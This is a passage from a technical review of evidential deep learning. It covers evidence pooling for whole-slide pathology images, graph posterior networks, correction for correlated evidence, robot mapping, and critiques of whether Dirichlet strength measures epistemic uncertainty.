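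| Copied from the slide | 1 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Correct | 0 or 1 | 0 | Grows without limit | Approaches 1 | Approaches 0 |

Without the penalty, more evidence lowers the variance term whichever label a patch has, so the network gives large and nearly equal amounts of evidence to both classes. At full weight, the penalty removes evidence for "healthy" when the copied label is "tumour", and vice versa. Vacuity for the most common tissue in the data can therefore be close to 0 or close to 0.9, depending on the penalty's weight. A softmax network's probability would be just as wrong, but only Dirichlet outputs have the arbitrary vacuity.

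### What evidence the nine healthy patches should carry

A model that classifies each patch separately should assign strong evidence for "healthy" to the nine healthy patches. If each of them has 18 units of evidence for that class, and the tumour patch has 18 units for "tumour", several ways of combining this evidence give the wrong label for the slide.

| Procedure | Evidence (tumour, healthy) | Probability of tumour | Vacuity |
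|---|---|---|---|
| Add the evidence | (18, 162) | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average the evidence | (1.8, 16.2) | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Reduced Dempster rule | (18, about 2 billion) | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Take the patch with the most tumour evidence | (18, 0) | 0.95 | 0.10 |

Alternatively, healthy patches could carry no evidence, because healthy tissue occurs on both kinds of slide. The evidence for the tumour slide then adds up to (18, 0), which is correct. But a healthy slide gets no evidence, and so has a vacuity of 1, however many patches the network has examined.

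A compromise works for slides with ten patches. If a healthy patch gives 1 unit of evidence and a tumour patch gives 100, addition yields (100, 9) for a slide with one tumour patch and (0, 10) for a healthy slide, and both are classified correctly with a probability above 0.9. But the ratio needed grows with the number of patches. Slides in one widely used collection have 11,753 patches on average, and at that size a single tumour patch would need to give more than 11,752 times the evidence of a healthy patch for the slide to be classified as tumour.

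The patches are also not independent. Suppose tumour slides and healthy slides are equally common, and every tumour slide has exactly one tumour patch among ten. After nine healthy patches, the probability of a tumour slide is 1/11, or 0.09, and a tenth healthy patch reduces it to zero. Treating the patches as independent would leave it at 0.26 after all ten. Healthy patches rule out a tumour slide only once all ten have been seen, and a rule that adds their evidence one patch at a time cannot represent this.

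### What mean, maximum and attention pooling keep

Most systems avoid adding patch evidence. They turn each patch into an embedding, pool the embeddings into one, and classify the result. Mean pooling averages the embeddings, so a single tumour patch among thousands hardly changes the outcome. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each feature, and attention pooling computes a weighted average with weights that the network learns:

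pooled embedding = a₁f(x₁) + … + aₙf(xₙ),

where f(x) is the embedding of patch x and the weights a₁, …, aₙ come from a softmax and add up to 1.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Keshvarikhojasteh, Aubreville and colleagues (2025) compared these choices using non-evidential classifiers. One of their datasets, CAMELYON16, has 399 slides of lymph nodes, some with breast cancer that has spread there. The slide score below is the probability that a randomly chosen tumour slide ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one. The location score is the area under the precision-recall curve for finding tumour patches, and is higher when high-scoring patches are more often tumour.

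| Pooling | Slide score | Location score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of embeddings | 0.58 | – |
| Maximum of embeddings | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| Attention-weighted embeddings | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| Maximum of patch probabilities | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Mean of patch probabilities | 0.58 | 0.78 |

Averaging patch probabilities located tumour best but classified slides worst. The slide labels were evidently good enough to teach this network which patches mattered, and the averaging then lost that information. The same happens in the worked example. With copied labels, a tumour patch scores 1 and healthy tissue 0.47, which ranks the patches perfectly, but the averages for the two slides are close, at 0.53 and 0.47.

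Maximum pooling of embeddings had the opposite fault, with a fairly good slide score but the lowest location score in the table. Keshvarikhojasteh and colleagues show a tumour slide that this method classified correctly even though its scores highlighted normal lymph tissue. Selecting the single most suspicious patch is also unreliable on large slides. If a classifier wrongly flags one healthy patch in a thousand, a healthy slide with 11,753 patches will have about twelve false alarms, and one is enough to classify the slide as positive.

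No later layer can restore information that pooling has removed. *In-Context Multiple Instance Learning* (2026) makes this point about models that learn a new task from a few labelled bags. If such a model compresses each bag before comparing bags and labels, it may discard features the task requires, because only the comparison can identify them. These losses affect every kind of classifier, and replacing the softmax with a Dirichlet output after pooling does not prevent them.

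### From a slide's evidence to a patch's uncertainty

An evidential classifier placed after the pooling step produces one Dirichlet distribution for the whole slide. It has no evidence for individual patches, because pooling has already merged them. Liu and Ji (2024) tried to obtain evidence for both the slide and its patches from slide labels alone in *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation*.

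Earlier methods used a patch's attention weight as a substitute for its label. Liu and Ji object that the network learns these weights to build a good slide embedding. The weights must also add to 1, so several tumour patches have to share that total, and with 11,753 patches the average weight is below 0.0001.

Their own method starts with a slide classifier g, which turns the pooled embedding into outputs for the two classes. They then skip the pooling step and apply the same classifier to one patch:

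T(x) = g(f(x)).

The argument for this uses a bag that contains only copies of patch x. Mean, maximum and attention pooling all return the embedding of x unchanged, and the bag's label is the label of x. A slide classifier that labels every possible bag correctly must therefore label every patch correctly. But no real slide consists of identical patches, and g was trained only on pooled embeddings. It may give a single patch high vacuity just because the patch's embedding is unlike the pooled ones.

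Liu and Ji therefore add a correction, or residual, from a small extra network r:

R(x) = T(x) + r(f(x)).

An exponential activation turns R(x) into evidence. Every patch on a healthy slide is known to be healthy, so the extra network learns from each one as a correctly labelled example. On a tumour slide, the method computes each patch's probability of tumour from T, rescales these probabilities to add up to 1, and uses them as weights to average the patches' evidence. The loss compares this average with the label "tumour". A patch with a low tumour probability has little influence on the average, so the loss does little to train the network to produce tumour evidence for it.

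In the ten-patch example, T might give the tumour patch a probability of 0.95 and each healthy patch 0.05. The rescaled weights are 0.68 and 0.036, compared with 0.1 for every patch under equal weighting. With 11,753 patches, the same probabilities would give the tumour patch a weight of only 0.0016, so on real slides the method needs T to give healthy patches probabilities very close to zero.

Liu and Ji also support this weighting with a proof that, under certain conditions, its loss is no larger than the loss from copying the label to every patch. They call it a tighter upper bound on the loss that correct patch labels would give, but the proof does not show that either loss is an upper bound. The proof also requires a convex loss, and they acknowledge that theirs is not convex.

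### Results with and without Dirichlet outputs

Liu and Ji tested the method on two artificial datasets and on CAMELYON16. In MNIST-bags, each bag contains about ten handwritten digits and is positive if one of them is a 9. In CIFAR10-bags, the items are small colour photographs, and a bag is positive if one of them shows a truck. The baselines included an ensemble of ten networks, dropout, an evidential slide classifier with the I-EDL loss, and Bayes-MIL, which learns a distribution over attention weights.

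One test measured whether confidence was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. The others measured whether it was higher for familiar items than for unfamiliar ones, which came from other image collections for the artificial bags and from prostate tissue for CAMELYON16. The table gives the average of these scores for single items, where 50 is what guessing would score and 100 is perfect. All the methods use attention pooling for the bag.

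| Source of the item's prediction | MNIST-bags | CIFAR10-bags | CAMELYON16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight, ordinary network | 59.2 | 52.2 | 40.6 |
| Attention weight, evidential network | 59.6 | 56.3 | 38.7 |
| Bag classifier T, ordinary network | 67.2 | 68.6 | – |
| Bag classifier T, dropout network | 71.5 | 66.4 | 83.7 |
| Bag classifier T, evidential network | 72.6 | 73.0 | 79.7 |
| Residual method R | 78.6 | 73.0 | 72.9 |

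An evidential output did little to improve predictions based on attention weights. Replacing those weights with T greatly improved them, even in ordinary networks, so judging items by the wrong quantity had caused much of the original problem. Dirichlet outputs then added about five points on MNIST-bags and four on CIFAR10-bags. The residual added another six on MNIST-bags and nothing on CIFAR10-bags. On CAMELYON16, the only real medical data in the study, the residual method scored lower than T without the residual, and a dropout network with no Dirichlet output scored highest.

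On CAMELYON16, the ensemble that used attention weights classified 96.1% of patches correctly, but it scored 50.3 at ranking tumour patches above healthy ones, which is no better than guessing. This failure would not have been visible from accuracy alone, because almost all the patches are healthy and a classifier can reach 96.1% without finding any tumour.

The averages also combine two abilities, recognising mistakes and recognising unfamiliar images. On CIFAR10-bags, the ordinary network with T scored 80.5 for telling its correct answers from its mistakes, compared with 63.8 for the evidential network with T. The evidential network was ahead only on unfamiliar images. Whole slides in CAMELYON16 showed the same trade-off. The ordinary attention network scored 72.1 at recognising its own mistakes and the residual method 61.6, while their scores for recognising prostate slides as unfamiliar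 were 41.9 and 82.5. The CAMELYON16 scores for mistakes rest on only about 17 errors per run, since there were 129 test slides and accuracy was about 87%.

Liu and Ji also trained the residual network with the bag's label copied to every item in positive bags. Its average score for single items was 71.7 on MNIST-bags, seven points lower than with their weighted version, and 68.8 on CIFAR10-bags, four points lower. Accuracy fell by two points on MNIST-bags and did not change on CIFAR10-bags. Copying labels therefore damaged the uncertainty estimates more than the predictions, as expected from the worked example.

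Adding Pandey and Yu's correction for examples without evidence raised the average for single items from 72.7 to 78.6 on MNIST-bags but lowered it from 76.4 to 73.0 on CIFAR10-bags. Liu and Ji did not measure calibration error.

### Replacing the missing labels

Another approach is to estimate the patch labels and then train on the estimates. *An Explainable and Evidential Multiple Instance Learning Framework* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents E2-MIL, which labels a patch "tumour" if its combined attention score exceeds 0.7. An evidential classifier learns from these labels and ignores any patch whose vacuity is 0.8 or more, to keep doubtful labels out of training. On three collections of kidney and lung cancer slides, E2-MIL classified 76%, 71% and 67% of patches correctly, compared with 59%, 67% and 66% for the best competing methods.

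E2-MIL also finds tumour regions differently from its competitors, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the evidential classifier. In principle, the filter could also keep patches it should remove. The classifier's loss has no KL penalty, so if similar patches keep receiving different labels, evidence for both classes can grow and vacuity can fall enough for those patches to pass the filter.

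When every slide contains cancer and only the subtype differs, a method like Liu and Ji's has no healthy slides, which are its only source of patches with certain labels. *ProtoPur* (2026) handles this case without Dirichlet outputs. It groups similar patches into clusters, estimates how consistently each cluster belongs to one subtype, and trains on labels from the purest clusters.

Evidential work on tissue images has continued. *Uncertainty Awareness Enables Efficient Labeling for Cancer Subtyping in Digital Pathology* (2025) adds evidential outputs to an existing image-learning method, using the ReLU activation that can stop a network from learning. *DPsurv* (2025) uses evidential fusion to predict patients' survival from whole slides. *SGPMIL* (Lolos and Christodoulidis, 2025) instead learns a distribution over attention scores to represent uncertainty about which patches matter.

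*When Foundation Models Disagree* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates uncertainty from disagreement among five large image models, each with its own slide classifier. On a task with 30 types of brain tumour, averaging the five predictions raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the recalls for all classes) from 0.72 for the best single model to 0.75. But the score for ranking correct answers above wrong ones fell from 0.65 to 0.59. Averaging improved the choice of class but hid disagreements that could have helped identify errors. The paper's method, CALIFUSE, had the same balanced accuracy as averaging and raised the ranking score to 0.78.

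Half of CALIFUSE's confidence score comes from comparing predictions across all models and all chunks of the slide. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, this mixes disagreement between models with differences between regions. If one chunk in ten clearly contains tumour and the other nine are clearly healthy, this part of the score is 0.53 out of 1, even if all five models agree completely on every chunk.

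## Adding up evidence from neighbours in a graph

In a citation network, the nodes are papers, the links are citations, and a node's features record the words in the paper's abstract. Each paper has its own subject, but people have labelled only a small share of the papers, and a classifier has to infer the subjects of the rest. Papers mostly cite others on the same subject (homophily), so a paper's neighbours can provide extra evidence about its subject when its own abstract is uninformative.

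*Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* (2020) describes an early evidential network for this task, which learns to give more evidence to nodes close to labelled ones. In *Graph Posterior Network* (2021), Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues objected that this design does not clearly distinguish between evidence from a node's own features and evidence from its neighbours. Their network, GPN, calculates the two one after the other.

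### Evidence from density

GPN first turns a paper's features into a short list of numbers, z. For each class k, it then estimates how densely the training papers of that class lie around z, and sets the evidence to

eₖ = N × P(z | k) × P(k),

where P(k) is the share of papers in the class and N is a fixed budget that controls the overall level of evidence.

Nothing in the 2018 network's loss keeps evidence low on unfamiliar inputs. A density, by contrast, has to integrate to 1, so raising it around the training papers lowers it elsewhere. Stadler and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that evidence approaches zero as a node's features move further from the training data. They give no such guarantee for unfamiliar papers that resemble familiar ones. They also use a different loss, the average cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution minus the distribution's entropy multiplied by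 a setting λ. The entropy term discourages excessive evidence.

The last step spreads the evidence along the links. For a node v,

e(v) = w₁e(1) + … + wₙe(n), and then α = e(v) + 1.

The weights come from personalised PageRank, a variant of Google's method for ranking web pages. It models a walker who starts at v, follows links at random, and has a fixed chance of jumping back to v at every step. A node's weight is the share of time the walker spends there, so near neighbours count for more than distant ones. The weights add up to 1, so GPN averages the evidence of a neighbourhood rather than summing it.

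### What neighbours should do to uncertainty

Stadler and colleagues based the design on three principles:

- Without links, a node's prediction should depend only on its own features, and should be more uncertain the more they differ from the training data.
- A node with low epistemic uncertainty should lower the epistemic uncertainty of its neighbours.
- A node should have higher aleatoric uncertainty if its neighbours do, or if their predictions conflict.

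The GPN paper measures epistemic uncertainty by total evidence and aleatoric uncertainty by the entropy of the mean prediction, and proves that GPN satisfies all three principles under these definitions. It justifies the third principle by arguing that conflicting neighbours create uncertainty that nothing can reduce.

Damke and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, dispute this. Uncertainty is irreducible only if it would remain with more data, and for a graph, more data means more nodes. In a molecule or a grid of pixels, a node keeps the same few neighbours however large the graph becomes, so a conflict persists. But in a standard model of how citation networks grow, a paper's expected number of links rises with the square root of the network's size. A paper with 4 links in a network of 1,000 papers would have about 40 once there were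 100,000. If most of the new neighbours resemble the paper, they will eventually outweigh a misleading one, so the conflict came from missing knowledge.

This argument works when the conflict comes from a few unrepresentative neighbours. But a paper on statistical genetics may keep drawing half its citations from statistics and half from genetics, and more citations would only confirm the split. It is hard to know beforehand which situation applies, as Damke and Hüllermeier acknowledge in *CUQ-GNN* (2024), and a single graph may contain both.

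### Averaging evidence or averaging distributions

Their alternative, LOP-GPN, keeps GPN's densities and uses PageRank weights, but it averages the neighbours' Dirichlet distributions instead of their evidence:

distribution for v = w₁Dir(α(1)) + … + wₙDir(α(n)).

Decision theorists call this linear opinion pooling. The result is a mixture, which can have several peaks.

Suppose there are two classes, and paper C has links to papers A and B. A has evidence (18, 0), B has (0, 18), and C has none of its own. The weights for C are 0.5 for itself and 0.25 for each neighbour. GPN gives C the evidence

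0.5 × (0, 0) + 0.25 × (18, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 18) = (4.5, 4.5),

which means Dir(5.5, 5.5), a single hump centred on equal probabilities. LOP-GPN gives it

0.5 × Dir(1, 1) + 0.25 × Dir(19, 1) + 0.25 × Dir(1, 19),

which is a flat floor with a peak at each end.

Both methods give each class a probability of 0.5, but they divide the uncertainty differently. Total uncertainty here is the entropy of the mean prediction, which is at most 0.69 for two classes. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of probability lists drawn from the distribution, and the epistemic part is the rest. The table compares this case with one where B also has evidence (18, 0).

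| Method and case | Probability of class 1 | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPN, neighbours agree | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| GPN, neighbours disagree | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| LOP-GPN, neighbours agree | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| LOP-GPN, neighbours disagree | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.35 |

Disagreement between neighbours increases only aleatoric uncertainty in GPN and only epistemic uncertainty in LOP-GPN. GPN's vacuity is 0.18 whether or not the neighbours disagree, so it cannot be used to detect the conflict. The same is true of vacuity when sensor views contradict each other.

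A drawback of the entropy-based measure is that it gives a paper with two well-informed but contradictory neighbours a higher epistemic uncertainty than a paper with no evidence. An equal mixture of A and B has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.52, while a node with no evidence, whose distribution is flat, has 0.19.

### Results on citation and shopping networks

Stadler and colleagues compared GPN with 13 other methods on eight datasets. In one test, they replaced the features of individual nodes with strong random noise and left their neighbours unchanged. On CoraML, a network of machine-learning papers, GPN classified 81.5% of the altered papers correctly. The four other methods whose results on this test appear in the main comparison reached at most 21%. Altered features fall where the densities are close to zero, so these papers contribute almost no evidence and the evidence from their neighbours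 determines the prediction.

The same averaging makes altered papers hard to detect. Total evidence before spreading separated altered papers from unaltered ones perfectly. After spreading, it scored 56.5 out of 100, where guessing scores 50. Anyone looking for damaged items therefore has to keep the evidence from before the averaging step. Stadler and colleagues also replaced links at random, which raised aleatoric uncertainty but left average epistemic uncertainty unchanged. They consider this reasonable because the average evidence in a neighbourhood does not change. However, total evidence therefore cannot be used to detect that the links have become meaningless.

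Damke and Hüllermeier repeated several of these tests with LOP-GPN. The table shows one in which they withheld some classes from training and then tried to detect nodes from those classes. All figures are percentages. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on the remaining classes, and the others give the chance that a node from a withheld class has higher uncertainty than a node from a remaining class.

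| Dataset | Accuracy, GPN | Accuracy, LOP-GPN | Epistemic, GPN | Epistemic, LOP-GPN | Aleatoric, GPN | Aleatoric, LOP-GPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoraML | 89.4 | 89.3 | 86.2 | 45.2 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| CiteSeer | 87.2 | 87.2 | 76.8 | 73.1 | 81.5 | 80.6 |
| PubMed | 93.8 | 93.2 | 73.0 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Amazon Photos | 91.5 | 94.0 | 86.5 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 83.9 |
| Amazon Computers | 82.2 | 90.3 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 79.2 | 88.1 |
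| OGBN Arxiv | 55.4 | 63.4 | 66.9 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 68.1 |

LOP-GPN looks clearly more accurate on the last three datasets, but part of the difference may come from a weaker rerun of GPN. Stadler and colleagues had reported 94.0% for GPN on Amazon Photos and 73.8% on OGBN Arxiv in the same kind of test. The results with noisy features are harder to accept, because Damke and Hüllermeier give GPN an accuracy of 17.9% on CoraML, while Stadler and colleagues measured 81.5% even on the altered papers. Damke and Hüllermeier also ran two versions of GPN with different link weights, and the two have exactly the same accuracy on all six datasets, which would happen if both networks gave every node the same class. LOP-GPN's large lead in this test is therefore not reliable evidence that its pooling rule is better.

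The detection scores also fit poorly with the theory behind LOP-GPN. A withheld class is a clear case of missing knowledge, but LOP-GPN's epistemic uncertainty detected it less well than GPN's on every dataset, and less well than its own aleatoric uncertainty. This is probably because the entropy-based measure attributes most of the uncertainty in a flat distribution to chance. Nodes of a withheld class tend to link to one another, so their mixtures are nearly flat.

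LOP-GPN did better when Damke and Hüllermeier discarded the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest, matching or beating GPN at almost every rejection rate. The exceptions came on three datasets with the same entropy-based measure, where accuracy fell among the nodes with LOP-GPN's most certain predictions. On a small artificial graph, Hofman and colleagues found that all of LOP-GPN's mistakes were in regions where its epistemic uncertainty was high, whereas GPN's uncertainty was spread more evenly.

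CUQ-GNN avoids choosing a pooling rule by having an ordinary graph network learn to combine the features of neighbouring nodes before the density step. One version reached 74.4% accuracy on OGBN Arxiv, but GPN was still most often the best at detecting withheld classes. No version of CUQ-GNN was best on every dataset, and none has GPN's guarantees.

### Does the uncertainty fall as the graph grows?

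Damke and Hüllermeier's objection depends on what would happen in a larger graph. Meneghini, Ferrini and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Epistemic Uncertainty in Node Classification through Information Growth* (2026). They generated artificial graphs with seven classes, enlarged them in steps from 500 to 10,000 nodes, and retrained each model at every size. Neighbourhoods in these graphs grow as the graph grows, so epistemic uncertainty should have fallen.

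The reducible uncertainty reported by GPN, LOP-GPN and CUQ-GNN stayed roughly constant as the graph grew. Meneghini and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which is minimised by a finite amount of evidence that depends on λ and not on the size of the graph. They also trained sets of 100 ordinary graph networks on resampled versions of each graph and measured how much the networks disagreed. On one of the two kinds of graph, this disagreement fell by 61% to 94%, depending on the architecture. LOP-GPN classifies conflict as reducible uncertainty, but the quantity it reports does not shrink with more data.

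### Neighbours that repeat one another

A larger neighbourhood helps only if the new neighbours bring new information. Ten papers from one laboratory may share authors, data and mistakes. In that case their evidence partly reflects a single observation, and adding it up counts that observation ten times.

Suppose there are three classes, and each of n items gives 3 units of evidence to the same class. Adding the evidence gives a vacuity of

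3 / (3 + 3n) = 1 / (1 + n).

If all the items are copies of one document, vacuity should stay at 0.5. Many real cases lie between copying and independence. When errors follow a normal distribution and any two have a correlation of ρ, n items are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones (quoted in Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*). Dirichlet evidence does not meet these conditions exactly, but the formula shows roughly how large the correction is.

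| Number of items | Probability of leading class, evidence added | Vacuity, evidence added | Vacuity, corrected for ρ = 0.5 | Vacuity, exact copies counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, any number of items provides at most as much evidence as two independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.1 the limit is ten. This weakens the argument from growing neighbourhoods. If a paper's new neighbours share sources of error, adding more of them will not remove all the uncertainty.

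GPN's averaging stops total evidence from growing with the number of copies if the weights add up to 1. According to Damke and Hüllermeier, however, the original experiments weighted each link by 1/√(d₁d₂), where d₁ and d₂ are the numbers of links the two nodes have. These weights can add up to more than 1. A node with 16 neighbours that have no other links receives a total weight of 16 × 1/√16 = 4 in a single step, so some evidence can still accumulate at well-connected nodes.

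Counting each source once is a common remedy, but it can discard useful information. Shao and colleagues calculated exact answers for an artificial problem in which two sources issue three reports each, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. If errors from the same source are uncorrelated, three agreeing reports from that source count as three independent reports. They count as 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 at a correlation of 1, the only case where counting each source once is correct. The experiments tested language models, not evidential networks. When told to count each source once, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744 cases with uncorrelated reports, and their answers moved further from the exact probabilities.

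A better correction requires information about how the items are related. *Not All Agreement Counts as Corroboration* (2026) uses a supplied record of where each output came from to decide which outputs may count separately, and treats the strength of their evidence as a different question. *Bayesian Classifier Fusion with an Explicit Model of Correlation* (2021) instead extends the Dirichlet distribution to represent correlations between different classifiers' outputs.

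### Repeated frames in robot mapping

Robots that build maps constantly face this problem because consecutive camera frames show nearly the same scene. *OmniMap* (2025) stores a Dirichlet distribution for each voxel, a small cube of space, and adds new counts to the distribution's parameters with every observation. The variance therefore falls as frames accumulate, and the formula treats a repeated viewpoint the same as a new one.

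*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with 50 nearby views. If an image network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.51 in every view, multiplying the probabilities across views and rescaling gives that class a probability of 0.88, although each view contained almost no information. The experiments used ordinary softmax networks, so this fault is not specific to Dirichlet outputs.

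They also found that calibrating the image network on single images hardly improves the calibration of the finished maps. For one network, Segformer, calibration error (with all classes weighted equally) fell from 0.124 to 0.114 on single images, but only from 0.451 to 0.450 on the maps. Tuning the same adjustment on the maps lowered their error to 0.176 but raised the error on single images to 0.546. The adjustment divides the logits by a constant τ, which has the same effect as counting each frame as 1/τ of a frame. It corrects for repetition by making the network underconfident on each frame. Averaging the frames' probabilities also tended to produce better-calibrated maps than multiplying them.

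In *Deep Inverse Sensor Models as Priors for evidential Occupancy Mapping*, Bauer, Kuhnert and Eckstein (2020) tested a correction on an evidential network. The network uses a car's radar to judge whether each cell of a map is free or occupied, including cells far from any radar echo. It tends to repeat the same guess about hidden areas across frames. When the researchers combined the frames with Dempster's rule, a slight bias towards "occupied" grew into confident errors.

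Their remedy sets a lower limit on the vacuity that the network's predictions can produce, and discounts each new frame by comparing its vacuity with that of the map. The discount factor is

γ = tanh(10 × (map vacuity − frame vacuity)),

or zero if the frame's vacuity is not the lower of the two. A further cap on γ keeps the map above the limit. A frame with a vacuity of 0.30 has a γ of 0.96 if the cell's vacuity is 0.50, and 0.46 if it is 0.35. Once the cell has reached 0.30, the frame changes nothing. Yager's rule then combines the discounted frame with the map, so that contradictions raise vacuity again.

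The table compares the resulting maps with reference maps made with a more precise laser scanner. Each score is the area that both maps assign to a category, as a percentage of the area that either map assigns to it.

| Method | Free | Occupied | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, every frame combined by Dempster's rule | 61.8 | 2.1 | 11.1 |
| Network, cell replaced when a frame has lower vacuity | 69.6 | 3.4 | 46.0 |
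| Network, repeated information discounted | 71.6 | 4.8 | 46.2 |
| Geometric radar model without a network | 76.7 | 6.0 | 63.6 |

The score for unknown cells quadrupled once the program stopped accumulating repeated guesses. Simple replacement, which also had the lower limit on vacuity, achieved almost all of this gain, so the discount formula itself contributed little for these cells. It helped more with free and occupied cells. The geometric model scored even higher in every category, probably because it evaluates only cells between the sensor and an echo, where separate measurements are largely independent.

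Because the discount depends only on vacuity, it ignores even an independent frame if that frame is no more certain than the map, whether the frame confirms the map or contradicts it. *EvidMTL* (2025) uses information from outside the opinions to give less weight to repeated measurements from similar viewpoints. A robot can do this because it records where its camera was, whereas a citation link does not show how much two papers have in common.

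## Whether the learned evidence measures knowledge

It makes sense to add the evidence from two documents, or to discount a camera frame because its vacuity is high, only if a unit of evidence represents a definite amount of support. Several papers from 2022 to 2024 argue that the units learned through ordinary evidential training do not, even when the network learns its task well.

### Labels carry no target for uncertainty

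Suppose a training set contains 100 photographs that a network cannot tell apart, 70 labelled "wolf" and 30 labelled "dog". The best prediction for another such photograph is a probability of 0.7 for "wolf". The network can learn this from the labels alone, because the average squared error and the average cross-entropy are both lowest at 0.7. Both losses are proper scoring rules, which Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024) define in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules* as losses that give a learner an incentive to predict the true probabilities.

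An evidential network also has to output a Dirichlet strength, and photographs have no label for it, so the loss has to supply the target. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, examined whether it can. They required that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the training set grows, and that the distribution over probabilities should shrink to a single point with unlimited data.

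Without a penalty, the 2018 loss fails the first requirement. For the wolf photographs, once the mean prediction is correct, the main loss equals

0.42 + 0.42 / (S + 1).

This falls as the Dirichlet strength S grows, whether the training set contains ten such photographs or ten million, so the best S is always infinite. The same happens with any convex loss, because its average over several lists of probabilities is never less than its value at their mean.

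Some evidential methods, mostly for predicting numbers, compute the loss from the mean prediction instead of averaging the loss over the distribution. The loss then doesn't depend on strength. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (7, 3) and (700, 300) have the same mean and therefore the same loss, so the strength a network learns depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting weights.

A different loss would not solve the problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extended the definition of a proper scoring rule to distributions over probabilities and concluded that virtually no such rule exists. For example, one coin is known to be fair, and another comes from a box in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. The correct distribution over the probability of heads puts all its weight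 at 0.5 for the fair coin, and half at 0 and half at 1 for the other. But a single toss of either coin has a 50% chance of heads, so any loss computed from one toss has the same average for both coins, and the same distributions minimize that average. Two tosses of the same coin would help, because a coin from the box gives the same result both times, but a training example usually has only one label.

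### Comparison with retrained networks

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reference distribution for testing whether a network's stated uncertainty is right. To obtain it, one would draw many fresh training sets of the same size, train an ordinary network on each, and record each network's prediction for the same input. The spread of these predictions reflects how much the answer depends on which data happened to be available.

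In the simple case of the wolf photographs, Dirichlet strength must increase by one with each additional label to match this reference. If n photographs have independent labels, the share of wolves varies between samples with a variance of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true probability of a wolf. A Dirichlet distribution with the same mean and strength S has a variance of p(1 − p)/(S + 1). The two are equal when S = n − 1, so a hundred photographs require a strength of 99 and ten thousand require 9,999.

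Jürgens and colleagues prove that the usual penalty cannot, in general, make the evidential distribution match the reference distribution. They show that the penalty's weight λ sets an "uncertainty budget", a limit on the total uncertainty that the network can distribute over the training examples. However, for any source of data, their theorem guarantees only that the two distributions differ for some value of λ and some input, so it does not rule out a good choice of λ.

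For their experiments, they generated two-class data with a single feature x between 0 and 0.5 and a true probability that ranged from 0.5 to 0.9. They estimated the reference distribution by drawing 100 training sets at each size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), and compared it with the distributions from evidential networks trained on the same numbers of examples. Without a penalty, networks trained on the averaged loss gave extremely narrow distributions. Adding a penalty widened the distributions, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially at values of x with no training data. The gap stayed fairly large at all six penalty weights tested between 0 and 0.5.

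Jürgens and colleagues also trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights. With the loss computed from the mean, the Dirichlet parameters varied widely between runs. With the averaged loss, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. Adding a penalty reduced both problems, so it stabilises training, but it does not make the uncertainty correct.

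The reference can be disputed, and Jürgens and colleagues do not treat it as the only correct measure of epistemic uncertainty. It depends on the network's architecture, the loss and the training procedure. Bengs and colleagues had already observed in 2022 that most methods have settings that directly affect the amount of uncertainty, and that a learner able to represent more functions will have more uncertainty. The same objection applies to ensembles and Bayesian networks. Evidential networks have the further problem that their uncertainty does not necessarily change with the amount of data.

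### A target set by the penalty

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what many of these networks learn. They start from a loss that adds the average cross-entropy over the Dirichlet distribution to λ times the divergence of that distribution from the flat one. For a single example, minimising this loss is equivalent to bringing the network's distribution as close as possible to a target Dirichlet distribution. The target's parameter is 1 + 1/λ for the labelled class and 1 for every other class, so each label in effect counts as 1/λ observations.

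When similar inputs have different labels, the network has to compromise between several such targets. The best compromise is

αₖ = 1 + ηₖ/λ,

where ηₖ is the true probability of class k. The number of training examples does not appear in this formula. If the network had actually counted n labels for the input, the parameters would be about 1 + nηₖ. It produces the distribution that would be correct after 1/λ observations, however many there were.

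Since the true probabilities add up to 1, total evidence at the optimum is always 1/λ. Vacuity is then K/(K + 1/λ), which gives the following values for ten classes.

| Penalty weight λ | Total evidence | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.001 |

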